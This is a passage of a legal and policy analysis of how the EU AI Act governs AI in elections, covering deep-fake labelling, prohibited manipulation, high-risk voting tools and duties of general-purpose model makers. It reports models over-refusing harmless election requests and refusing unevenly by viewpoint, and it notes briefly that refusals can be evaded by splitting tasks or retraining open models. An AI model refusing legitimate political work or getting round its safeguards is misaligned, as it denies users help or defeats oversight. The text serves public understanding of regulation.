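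There are good reasons for the final version. The Act refers to personal and non-professional activity, and does not mention political effect or audience size. Ordinary people would find it hard to tell when a joke about a neighbour becomes a contribution to public debate. The draft rule would have burdened people who criticise officials most, and the fines were designed for companies. Under the exemption, the provider must still mark the video, and any national law against what the supporter did still applies.

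However, it is hard to see how trying to influence strangers' votes can be "purely" personal. The final guidelines still require a person to act in both a personal and a non-professional capacity, but the social-media example leaves the "personal" requirement with little effect. An unlabelled video misleads viewers just as much when its maker is unpaid, and adding a label takes little effort. The draft guidelines therefore fit the purpose of Article 50 better. A narrower version, limited to realistic deep fakes of candidates during a campaign, would have addressed most concerns about jokes and local criticism.

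The draft also denied the exemption to criminal activity. The final section on personal use does not repeat this, so it is unclear whether the supporter would lose the exemption if the video also broke a national election law. The Court of Justice could adopt the stricter view. Unless it does, an authority would struggle to justify fining someone who had relied on the Commission's example.

### Who signed the code?

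By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to a list kept by the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labels, and some had signed both. Those that signed the part on marking included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google announced its decision on 24 July and presented SynthID as part of its contribution (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

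The list does not include xAI, TikTok, Amazon, Apple or Midjourney. Companies may comply in other ways, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign or that they break the law. News sites, advertising agencies and a few public bodies, such as the National Bank of Romania, signed the labelling part. No major political party appears on the list, although parties produced much of the AI content that researchers have found in European campaigns.

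The European Commission explains that signatories to the code can rely on the same measures in every member state, whereas other companies have to convince each national authority separately. It advises non-signatories to compare their measures with the code and account for the differences. Authorities may also reduce a signatory's fine if it has carried out its commitments. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

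### Who enforces Article 50?

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50 through the EU's system for checking product compliance. The AI Office supervises a chatbot or generator when the same company makes the underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore check the marks in a video from OpenAI's own generator, while a national authority would deal with a party that published the video without a label. Authorities can act on a complaint or on their own initiative.

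Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026, only nine had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had named one or had plans under way, and six had named neither. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor four days after the labelling duty began. A Danish candidate would have had a right to complain about an unlabelled deep fake but no national AI authority to complain to.

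By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* concludes that member states did notify their authorities. The two counts may measure different things, because a country can have many bodies that supervise particular products and still lack one with clear responsibility for political deep fakes. Having 2,000 authorities would not necessarily help a candidate with three days left if she could not tell which one to contact.

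Early EU-level enforcement concerned parts of the Act other than marking and labelling. On 1 September 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A month later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement.

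A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional or negligent. Article 50 sets no deadline for a decision, so a fine for a video released three days before a vote would almost certainly come too late to help the candidate.

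### What Article 50 means for the four senders

| Sender | Must the sender label the video? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign team | Yes | The party used AI professionally |
| Private supporter | Probably not | The final guidelines exempt personal deep fakes on social media |
| News site | Yes, and the article too | The operator used AI professionally, and nobody reviewed the text |
| Foreign contractor | Yes | The work is paid and aims at voters in the EU |

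The campaign team is the easiest sender to punish. The deployer is the party rather than the staff who made the video, and the party's official account shows who published it. When setting the fine, an authority would also hold it against the party that the team left out the label while trying to deceive voters.

Whether the supporter must label the video depends on the personal-use exemption. Either way, the company behind the video generator must mark the output, so the platform or a fact-checker might detect that it is AI-made. The company does not have to add a visible label on the supporter's behalf.

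The news site's operator is the deployer even though the process was automatic. If the operator is a small company with an annual turnover of €200,000, the maximum fine is €6,000. A site that earns more than that from sensational stories might treat the fine as a business expense.

The duty applies even if the contractor works outside the EU, because the Act covers foreign deployers who direct their output at people in the Union. If the contractor works under the control of a foreign state body, that body may be the deployer. Bots that answer voters automatically would also need to disclose that they are AI. But an authority may never identify the contractor or collect a fine. A well-funded operation could also build its own generator that does not mark its output. This would breach Article 50(2) as well, but fact-checkers would have no watermark to find.

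## When does the AI Act ban or strictly regulate AI that influences voters?

The AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and a lost vote may not count as significant harm. AI systems built to influence how people vote are legal but high-risk, and their providers and deployers will face strict duties from 2 December 2027. The withdrawal video might fall under the ban, but the commercial generator used to make it is unlikely to be high-risk.

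### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies from selling manipulative AI systems and deployers from using them. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) stresses that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met.

| Condition | Meaning | Withdrawal video |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because a realistic fake without a label deceives viewers |
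| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect is to change materially what people do | Met if it keeps supporters at home or moves them to another candidate |
| Impaired decision | People lose much of their ability to make an informed decision, and so decide differently | Met for voters who believe it |
| Significant harm | The decision harms someone significantly, or is reasonably likely to | Disputed |

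The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory cites the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique, in which images flash during a video too quickly for viewers to notice consciously. Deceptive techniques matter more in politics, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission does not require a human intention to deceive, as long as the system uses such a technique. A company could therefore breach the ban with a chatbot that learned during training to mislead people, so the ban would cover some of the "careless influence" that CETEP wants EU law to address.

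The campaign team could argue that its staff deceived the voters and that the generator only produced the images. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, because it refers to a system that "deploys" the technique. But the Commission says that a visible label on a deep fake reduces the risk of deception. That advice would be pointless if a deep fake could never be a deceptive technique.

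### What counts as lawful persuasion?

In its guidelines, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper's summary, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it involves explaining what the AI system is for and how it works. Privacy World adds that it must respect individual autonomy.

A party may lawfully use a chatbot that introduces itself as the party's AI and argues passionately about hospital closures. If the chatbot instead poses as an undecided neighbour, it is deceptive even if every fact it gives about the hospital is true, but the Act bans it only if significant harm is likely. The Act is therefore narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation, which hold that tricking someone can be wrong even if it does not harm them.

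### Is a lost vote a significant harm?

Recital 29 of the Act describes significant harm as, "in particular", an important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A voter who stays at home because of the withdrawal video suffers none of these. Her vote would almost certainly not have changed the result, and ordinary campaigning routinely changes people's votes. There is also a good reason to read the ban narrowly. A broad reading would let officials decide which political persuasion is harmful, and fines reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

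However, the words "in particular" leave room for other harms, and Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to another person or to a group. The candidate may lose a seat and its salary. Her supporters lose the chance to vote for her and cannot get it back after polling day. An authority need only show that harm was reasonably likely, not that the video changed the result.

Harm is easier to show when a false claim keeps a voter from achieving what she intended than when an argument changes her mind. Scale also matters. The ban is unlikely to cover a fake seen by 200 people, but it could plausibly cover one that reaches hundreds of thousands three days before a close vote. Even then, an authority would probably start with Article 50, which only requires it to prove that a label was missing.

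The guidelines do little to settle the matter. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises them for not focusing directly on elections and for giving no concrete election examples. An example about a false polling date would have shown authorities whether the Commission regards a lost vote as harm. The Partnership also wants the EU to study the effects of AI after elections, using real incidents.

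If it does, the prohibition would most clearly apply to the campaign team and the foreign contractor. Believing the rumour would not be a defence for the operator of the news site, because a distorting effect is enough, even without intent. The supporter could again claim the exemption for personal use, but the Commission's generous example about social media comes from its guidelines on labelling and may not apply to a prohibition.

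### Exploiting vulnerable voters

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have the aim or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require deception or an impaired ability to decide. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must again go beyond lawful persuasion.

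Article 5(1)(b) could protect a voter who cannot pay for heating from a chatbot that gives accurate information but plays on their panic about money, because Recital 29 gives extreme poverty as an example of an economic vulnerability. A comfortable homeowner who worries about mortgage rates, or someone who is merely lonely, probably falls outside the provision. An automated caller that frightens elderly people by telling them they could lose their pensions if they vote would be a clearer case of exploitation. The harm requirement is again an obstacle, and a greater one here, because Article 5(1)(b) mentions harm to the targeted person or another person but not to a group.

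### Sexual deep fakes of politicians

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and other AI systems that make sexual images of real people. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, made without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

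A politician depicted in this way does not have to prove that the image misled anyone or caused significant harm. Labelling the image is no defence, so the ban also covers labelled sexual deep fakes, which rules on disclosure and falsehood usually allow.

The ban applies to providers if the system is intended for such images. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them without significant technical changes and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law even if it never advertised the system for this purpose. The ban applies to deployers only when they use the system to make such material, so it does not cover someone who only reposts an image. The cartoonish painted bodies in the Austrian art case would not be realistic enough for the ban to apply.

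National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

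### Which election systems are high-risk?

Point 8(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software that campaigns use for administration and logistics.

The European Commission explains how it reads these words in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It published the draft on 19 May and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

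In the draft, voting behaviour includes the decision whether to vote. Elections at every level count, from a town council to the European Parliament. Whether the system works and who uses it make no difference, so an advocacy group's chatbot is treated like a party's. News media mostly fall outside the category, but a party-run outlet or a newspaper that offers AI voting advice may fall within it.

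Whether a system is high-risk depends almost entirely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission says that a system must be aimed at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A recommendation system that shows users some political posts among other content is therefore not high-risk, however much it affects opinion. Under Article 25, anyone who adapts a general chatbot to canvass voters becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, regardless of how the original provider described the chatbot.

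The European Commission gives these election examples on its AI Act information site:

| Classification | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Targeting and delivery of political advertisements; a chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy; AI voting advice |
| Not high-risk | Scheduling rallies; predicting donations; drafting slogans for a party to review and deliver; neutral information from election authorities; scanning ballots |
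| Exempt under Article 6(3) | Checking the tone of campaign texts that people have already written |

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls within a listed use but poses no significant risk. The provider must show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, as ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out. Most software that targets political advertisements therefore cannot use it. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot gain the exemption merely by adding a human reviewer. Nor can it do so by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts, because authorities will assess the parts together.

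The Commission's example about slogans is the least convincing. It reasons that a generator which drafts campaign material is "not intended to influence the outcome" because the party reviews and delivers the result. But a slogan is meant to win votes, and voters may see the generated wording unchanged. The Commission's reasoning would be easier to defend if it relied only on the exclusion for indirect exposure, though that exclusion would still cover a good deal of persuasive content.

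On either reasoning, the generator behind the withdrawal video is not high-risk, because it is a general tool and the campaign team chooses and publishes the video. The contractor's automated accounts are high-risk if someone built them to argue with voters, since they then have an electoral purpose and voters read their output directly. Classifying them as high-risk would achieve little, because people running a covert operation will not register their system. The Commission accepts this when it describes the high-risk rules as product safety for legitimate uses and leaves foreign interference to other EU laws.

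### What democracy advocates want changed

European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) is more positive about this draft than about the guidelines on prohibitions. The organisation had feared that the requirement of intention would leave almost nothing in the category, but it now finds the scope much broader than expected. It expects the draft to be final by the end of 2026.

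The organisation's main request is that AI used for voter analytics count as high-risk when its results feed directly into messages for voters. A system that a polling institute uses to describe the electorate falls outside point 8(b) if it is used only to inform the public. A party could use the same analysis to choose which voters to target with frightening messages about crime. The change would follow the Commission's approach to split systems, but it would need careful wording because the Act expressly excludes tools whose output voters never see.

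It also asks for a separate entry for recommendation systems that a company tunes to promote or suppress electoral content. It would also state explicitly that software for detecting cyberattacks on election databases, or for checking voter lists, is not high-risk. An error in a voter list can stop someone from voting, so the exclusion is less clearly justified for software that checks these lists.

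### A party's persuasion chatbot

A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters is the clearest high-risk case, because its purpose is electoral and voters talk to it directly. None of the exemptions in Article 6(3) applies, since persuading a voter is not a narrow procedural task.

High-risk status does not make the chatbot illegal. The party may run it if the party meets the high-risk duties, tells voters they are dealing with AI and stays within lawful persuasion. If the party gives the chatbot a false identity and invented news about a rival's withdrawal, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) could apply, and meeting the high-risk duties would not excuse a breach.

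### A voting-advice tool

Voting-advice tools, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany, compare a person's answers on political issues with the parties' positions. The Commission regards an AI version as high-risk because its personal recommendations can steer people towards a party. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring system may not be an AI system, in which case the Act does not apply to it.

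In *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), a record of written questions in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, a member of parliament raised reports that AI voting aids were misleading voters in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen before the local elections of March 2026. Some reportedly recommended parties that did not exist. One of the sites, keus.nl, used Anthropic's Claude, and its creator took it offline. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, shared the concern but answered that no Dutch body had the power to act against such tools. He advised parties that found mistakes to contact the makers themselves.

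Some designs are harder to classify. Wahl.Chat, which a team of researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, answers questions such as where a party stands on climate policy. In *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), its founder, Michel Schimpf, said that it relies on party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto contains no answer. If it only reports positions, it resembles the neutral information service that the Commission leaves outside point 8(b), but it becomes a voting-advice tool once it names the party that best matches the voter's views.

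### A general chatbot asked whom to vote for

Many voters ask ChatGPT instead of using specialised voting advice tools. In October 2025, eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election, the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of chatbots used for this purpose. According to its press release, *AP warns* (2025), the authority compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with the voting advice tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

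The authority gave the chatbots invented voters whose views were typical of particular parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien put the number at 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) says the chatbots had to name the three best matches and gives a total of 1,500 profiles. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since 15 parties had won seats at the previous election, which would mean 3,000 profiles.

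The chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80 per cent. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, those two should have come first in about 13 per cent of cases. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even to voters whose views matched theirs exactly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes" in its part of the spectrum.

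The test showed that the chatbots gave bad advice, but it did not measure how that advice affected voters. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots rarely put first, later won the most votes.

Other tests suggest that the bias varies from one election to another. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues ran popular language models through a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election. The most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties, but they generally leaned towards the centre or left of centre, not towards both ends of the political spectrum. The Dutch authority later tested five chatbots for the municipal elections. According to the technology company Beeble, fewer than 1 per cent of their recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often do well in Dutch towns.

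The European Commission says a general chatbot is not high-risk on this ground if its provider has built in sufficient safeguards, for instance if the chatbot clearly refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral facts about the election. This implies that a chatbot without such safeguards could be high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the idea but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting", and asks the Commission to explain which safeguards are enough.

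The implied rule has a weak legal basis. A company that sells a chatbot for homework, recipes and computer code does not intend to influence elections, and the Commission itself says that being capable of influence is not enough. Parliament and the Council covered foreseeable misuse in the ban on nudification, but point 8(b) mentions only intention, so a court could reject the Commission's reading. The provider would have a weaker case if it advertised the chatbot as a voting guide, or kept a feature that recommends parties after studies had shown what the feature does.

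The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks AI that gives voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements, and it called on chatbot companies to prevent their chatbots from giving such advice. It would be a mistake, however, for chatbots to refuse to discuss politics altogether. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants in his research who had no university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. He draws the line between asking about parties and asking for a recommendation. This distinction respects voters' right to receive information and is close to the one in the Commission's draft.

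### What high-risk status requires

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of its data and write technical documentation. The provider must also build in event logs and a way for people to oversee the system, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then certifies that the system complies, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The Act lets providers of election systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without outside inspection. After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

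For a voting-advice tool, accuracy would be the most useful of these duties. The Act sets no minimum accuracy score, but a provider could hardly claim that a tool is accurate if it never recommends the CDA to someone who agrees with that party on everything.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The maximum fines are the same as for breaches of Article 50.

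Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use the system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. They must also state who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

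Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A political party normally belongs to none of these groups. If the German federal agency that runs Wahl-O-Mat replaced it with an AI system, the agency would have to assess the system's effect on voters' rights, but a party that sends a persuasion chatbot to a million voters would not. This difference is hard to justify, since the Commission expects parties and candidates to be the main users of such systems. A party may still need a data protection assessment under the GDPR, but that assessment has a different starting point and may not cover the effect on political debate.

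### The elections that come first

Several national elections in 2027 will take place before the high-risk duties start to apply in December. Estonia elects its parliament in March and Finland in April, and France chooses a president in the spring. Parliamentary elections in Slovakia and Poland are due by the autumn. If their parliaments serve full terms, Spain and Greece will also vote before December, while Italy could vote before or after the duties start to apply.

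The prohibitions and the labelling rules apply to all these campaigns, but they do not require a voting-advice tool to be accurate. A company that launches an AI voting guide for the French election may not have to meet the high-risk duties even after December 2027, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

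## What must makers of general-purpose AI models do about disinformation?

Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess whether their models could help someone manipulate large numbers of people, and keep that risk acceptable. Makers of smaller models do not have to assess this risk. The AI Act does not require a model to refuse every request for disinformation, so the company whose model produced the withdrawal video would break these rules only if its general precautions were inadequate, no matter which of the four senders used the model.

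### Which models carry systemic risk?

Article 53 requires every maker of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires makers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Neither article governs what a model generates. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Many video generators therefore qualify.

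Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the number of operations, C, as follows:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 405-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version needed about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet the smaller version was one of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues found to slant political posts while polishing them.

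Under Article 52, a maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The maker may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission considers the number of users as well as technical capability, so it could designate a less capable model that millions of voters consult.

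The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Anyone can write a false article with a much weaker model or without AI, so the rules are better suited to the risks that advanced models add, such as long, persuasive conversations with many voters at once.

### What Article 55 requires

Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must protect each model and its physical infrastructure against attack, which matters for disinformation because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's controls.

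*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. The code is voluntary and separate from the 2026 code on marking and labelling. Its deadlines for a first incident report run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

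There is no specific reporting deadline for election interference. Even if the withdrawal video counted as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, and the model's maker learnt of the model's role on the day the video appeared, the maker could wait until 12 days after the vote to report it. A single video might not count as such a breach, particularly as the Charter's voting rights do not cover national elections.

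### How disinformation moved through the drafts

Recital 110 lists the "facilitation of disinformation" among the possible systemic risks. It also mentions negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 110*). A recital creates no duty, so the drafters of the code had to decide which of these risks companies would always assess.

| Version | Manipulation | Wider harm to democracy |
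|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, together with large-scale disinformation and election interference | Partly covered by the same entry |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list | Signatories must consider it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the main list | Signatories may consider it |
| Final code, July 2025 | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | Signatories must consider it when identifying further risks |

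The other three risks on the final list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and large-scale cyberattacks.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that companies would have too much freedom to decide when election manipulation was serious enough to matter. The third draft drew a sharper protest from members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They said it made assessing risks to democracy and fundamental rights voluntary, which the legislators had not intended.

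The final text was a compromise. Signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes democratic processes, freedom of expression and false content, but they need to treat one of these as a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact in the EU and can spread at scale. This test comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is probably the best explanation for why the main list is short. Under the same test, a company can conclude that false news articles are a problem for society but not a systemic risk of its model.

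The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) still found the final wording too abstract. It claimed that the code mentions democracy-related risks only under manipulation, but the code's list of examples also refers to democratic processes. Its complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the code sets no score at which a model becomes too persuasive. With the third draft, the European Commission (2025) had told stakeholders not to expect numerical performance indicators in the final version.

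### What counts as harmful manipulation?

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be large groups of people or individuals who make high-stakes decisions, and the methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the recipient. The drafters single out multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The Act's ban on manipulative systems applies only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, but signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation for every model the safety chapter covers.

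The foreign contractor's network of invented voters fits the definition well, but a chatbot that mistakenly tells someone a candidate has withdrawn does not, because nobody planned the error. The code lists a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk, but the company must then decide whether the resulting risk is systemic. The unplanned slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured raises the same difficulty. It could affect more voters than a deliberate campaign, and the researchers conclude that existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with it.

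### How a company assesses the risk

A signatory starts by describing how the harm might happen. For example, a foreign agency might use the model to run 10,000 fake accounts posing as Slovak voters during a campaign. The signatory then collects evidence about similar operations, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before releasing the model.

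The testers' tools and skills should match those of the people who might misuse the model. Where appropriate, testers also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough for most evaluations. Independent outside experts must also test the model, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe.

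That last exception could weaken the assessment of political persuasion. A company may use a model released before July 2025 as its safe reference if it knows the model well and has no other reason to think the risk unacceptable. GPT-4o was on the market by then, and experiments have shown that it shifts people's political opinions. A company that ignored those results could treat an equally persuasive new model as safe.

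METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework includes harmful manipulation alongside the other three main risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took different approaches before the Commission could enforce the rules. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, and reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

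Google's critical level covers models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A model below that level can still write a convincing false article on request. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation in the EU despite its choice, because it signed the code a few months later.

Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and reports, but they publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details from them. Voters and candidates will therefore often have to trust the AI Office to notice a weak assessment.

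### Company rules on political misuse

Usage policies address individual users more directly. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited political campaigning, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic relaxed its policy in September 2025, replacing a general ban on campaign content with rules focused on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters.

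Both policies would forbid the withdrawal video, but OpenAI's would also forbid an honest campaign leaflet. Anthropic's policy is closer to the distinction European courts draw between deception and ordinary political speech. A company is freer than a state to restrict lawful speech on its service, but if every major provider refuses to help with campaigning, smaller parties may suffer most.

These policies are contract terms, so the usual penalty is a closed account. Companies can enforce them only if they notice the misuse. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write German-language posts about Germany's election that year. The maker of a commercial model may detect the contractor but is less likely to notice the supporter, who makes one video and then stops.

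### Do models refuse to write election disinformation?

In an early large test in 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere gave 13 language models 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation campaign could use in the United Kingdom. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also rejected harmless requests about elections, and refused more often when the requested content took a right-wing perspective.

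Those models are now old, so the results do not show how often models on sale in late 2026 would comply. A more lasting problem with refusals is that a post attacking a candidate's tax policy looks the same whether a party member or a foreign agent requests it. A model that refuses all such requests restricts legitimate politics, and one that refuses only those from the right favours one side. Requests for a forged statement that a candidate has withdrawn are easier to reject, but users can disguise their purpose or divide the work into tasks that look innocent.

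The British test also provides little evidence of how a model would behave in Slovak, Greek or Estonian. A model may recognise a well-known conspiracy theory in English but miss a local rumour in a language that made up little of its training data. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to reliably predict behaviour outside the test. A company would struggle to meet that standard if it relied on English results to clear a model for all EU elections.

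A model that refused every request for disinformation could still influence users in subtler ways. When Tsirtsis and colleagues studied how models slant their edits of users' posts, they had to discard only a few refusals, mostly caused by offensive content. The correlation between each model's stated opinions and the slant of its edits was moderate, at 0.41. Models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism, for example, but slanted their edits against it. Testing a model by asking for its opinions would therefore miss part of its influence. When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions, the slant of the edits shifted predictably, so a company that builds on a model can also steer it.

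### Who signed the code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. That chapter contains the commitments on manipulation.

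Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta later signed the marking part of the 2026 code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the 2025 code either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The European Commission has promised that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that did not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not have to use the code's definition of manipulation or its list of four risks.

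### Models that anyone can download

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have released models whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The maker of such a model cannot see what users ask, close an account or filter the answers. It can train the model to refuse some requests, but others can undo this with a little more training. The foreign contractor could do this and then produce posts without leaving any record at an AI company.

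Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes. Makers of models with systemic risk must assess the risk of manipulation before release. Under the code, signatories are to consider how the model will be released and whether someone might remove its safeguards. An assessment of an open model should therefore assume that determined users will get around its refusals.

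Smaller open models largely fall outside these duties. A person who modifies one will rarely become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines the modification must normally use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes far less. The modifier may still have duties as the provider or deployer of an AI system, such as marking output or labelling a deep fake, but people running a covert operation will ignore them.

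A ban on open models would also take away significant benefits. Outside researchers can study open models without the maker's permission, and eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined were open. Small newsrooms and parties can adapt them to their own language without depending on a large foreign company. Weaker models can already produce ordinary disinformation, so a ban on new releases would prevent little of it. Restrictions are easier to justify for a model that adds something new, such as the ability to persuade thousands of voters individually, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

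### What can the AI Office do?

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
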